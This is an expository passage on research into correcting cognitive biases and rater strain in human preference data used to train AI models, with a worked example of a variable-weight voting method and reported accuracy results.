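Suppose k is 10, θ is 0.5, and the model estimates a 72% chance of bias in each of the seven votes for answer A and a 20% chance in each of the three votes for B. β is then 0.10 for each vote for A and 0.95 for each vote for B. In the best fit to all ten votes, B scores about 2.0 higher than A, although seven of the ten raters chose A.

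The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first information they receive. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a model trained with the variable β gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 2% after training with a fixed β. The method worked only for biases that the detector could identify reliably. Compared with fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the detector identified more than 85% of the time, but by no more than one point for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time.

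The experiment involved no real harm ratings, and a shared impression may be hard to detect from a choice alone. A detector that flagged every vote for A would also overrule raters who understood the danger and thought the help was worth it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but argue that they correct only errors that psychologists have documented for decades. With separate harm ratings, a developer could at least check whether the overruled raters had seen the harm.

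Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for effects of strain on raters' choices, but they have no rater data yet. Strain might come from the comparisons themselves, or carry over from other work such as labelling disturbing material. Public datasets rarely record breaks, workload or what a rater saw earlier in the day. The planned pilot would therefore look for an unusually intense style of emotional support in the answers of publicly available models. That style could have many other causes, so a convincing test would require companies to record raters' working conditions along with their choices.
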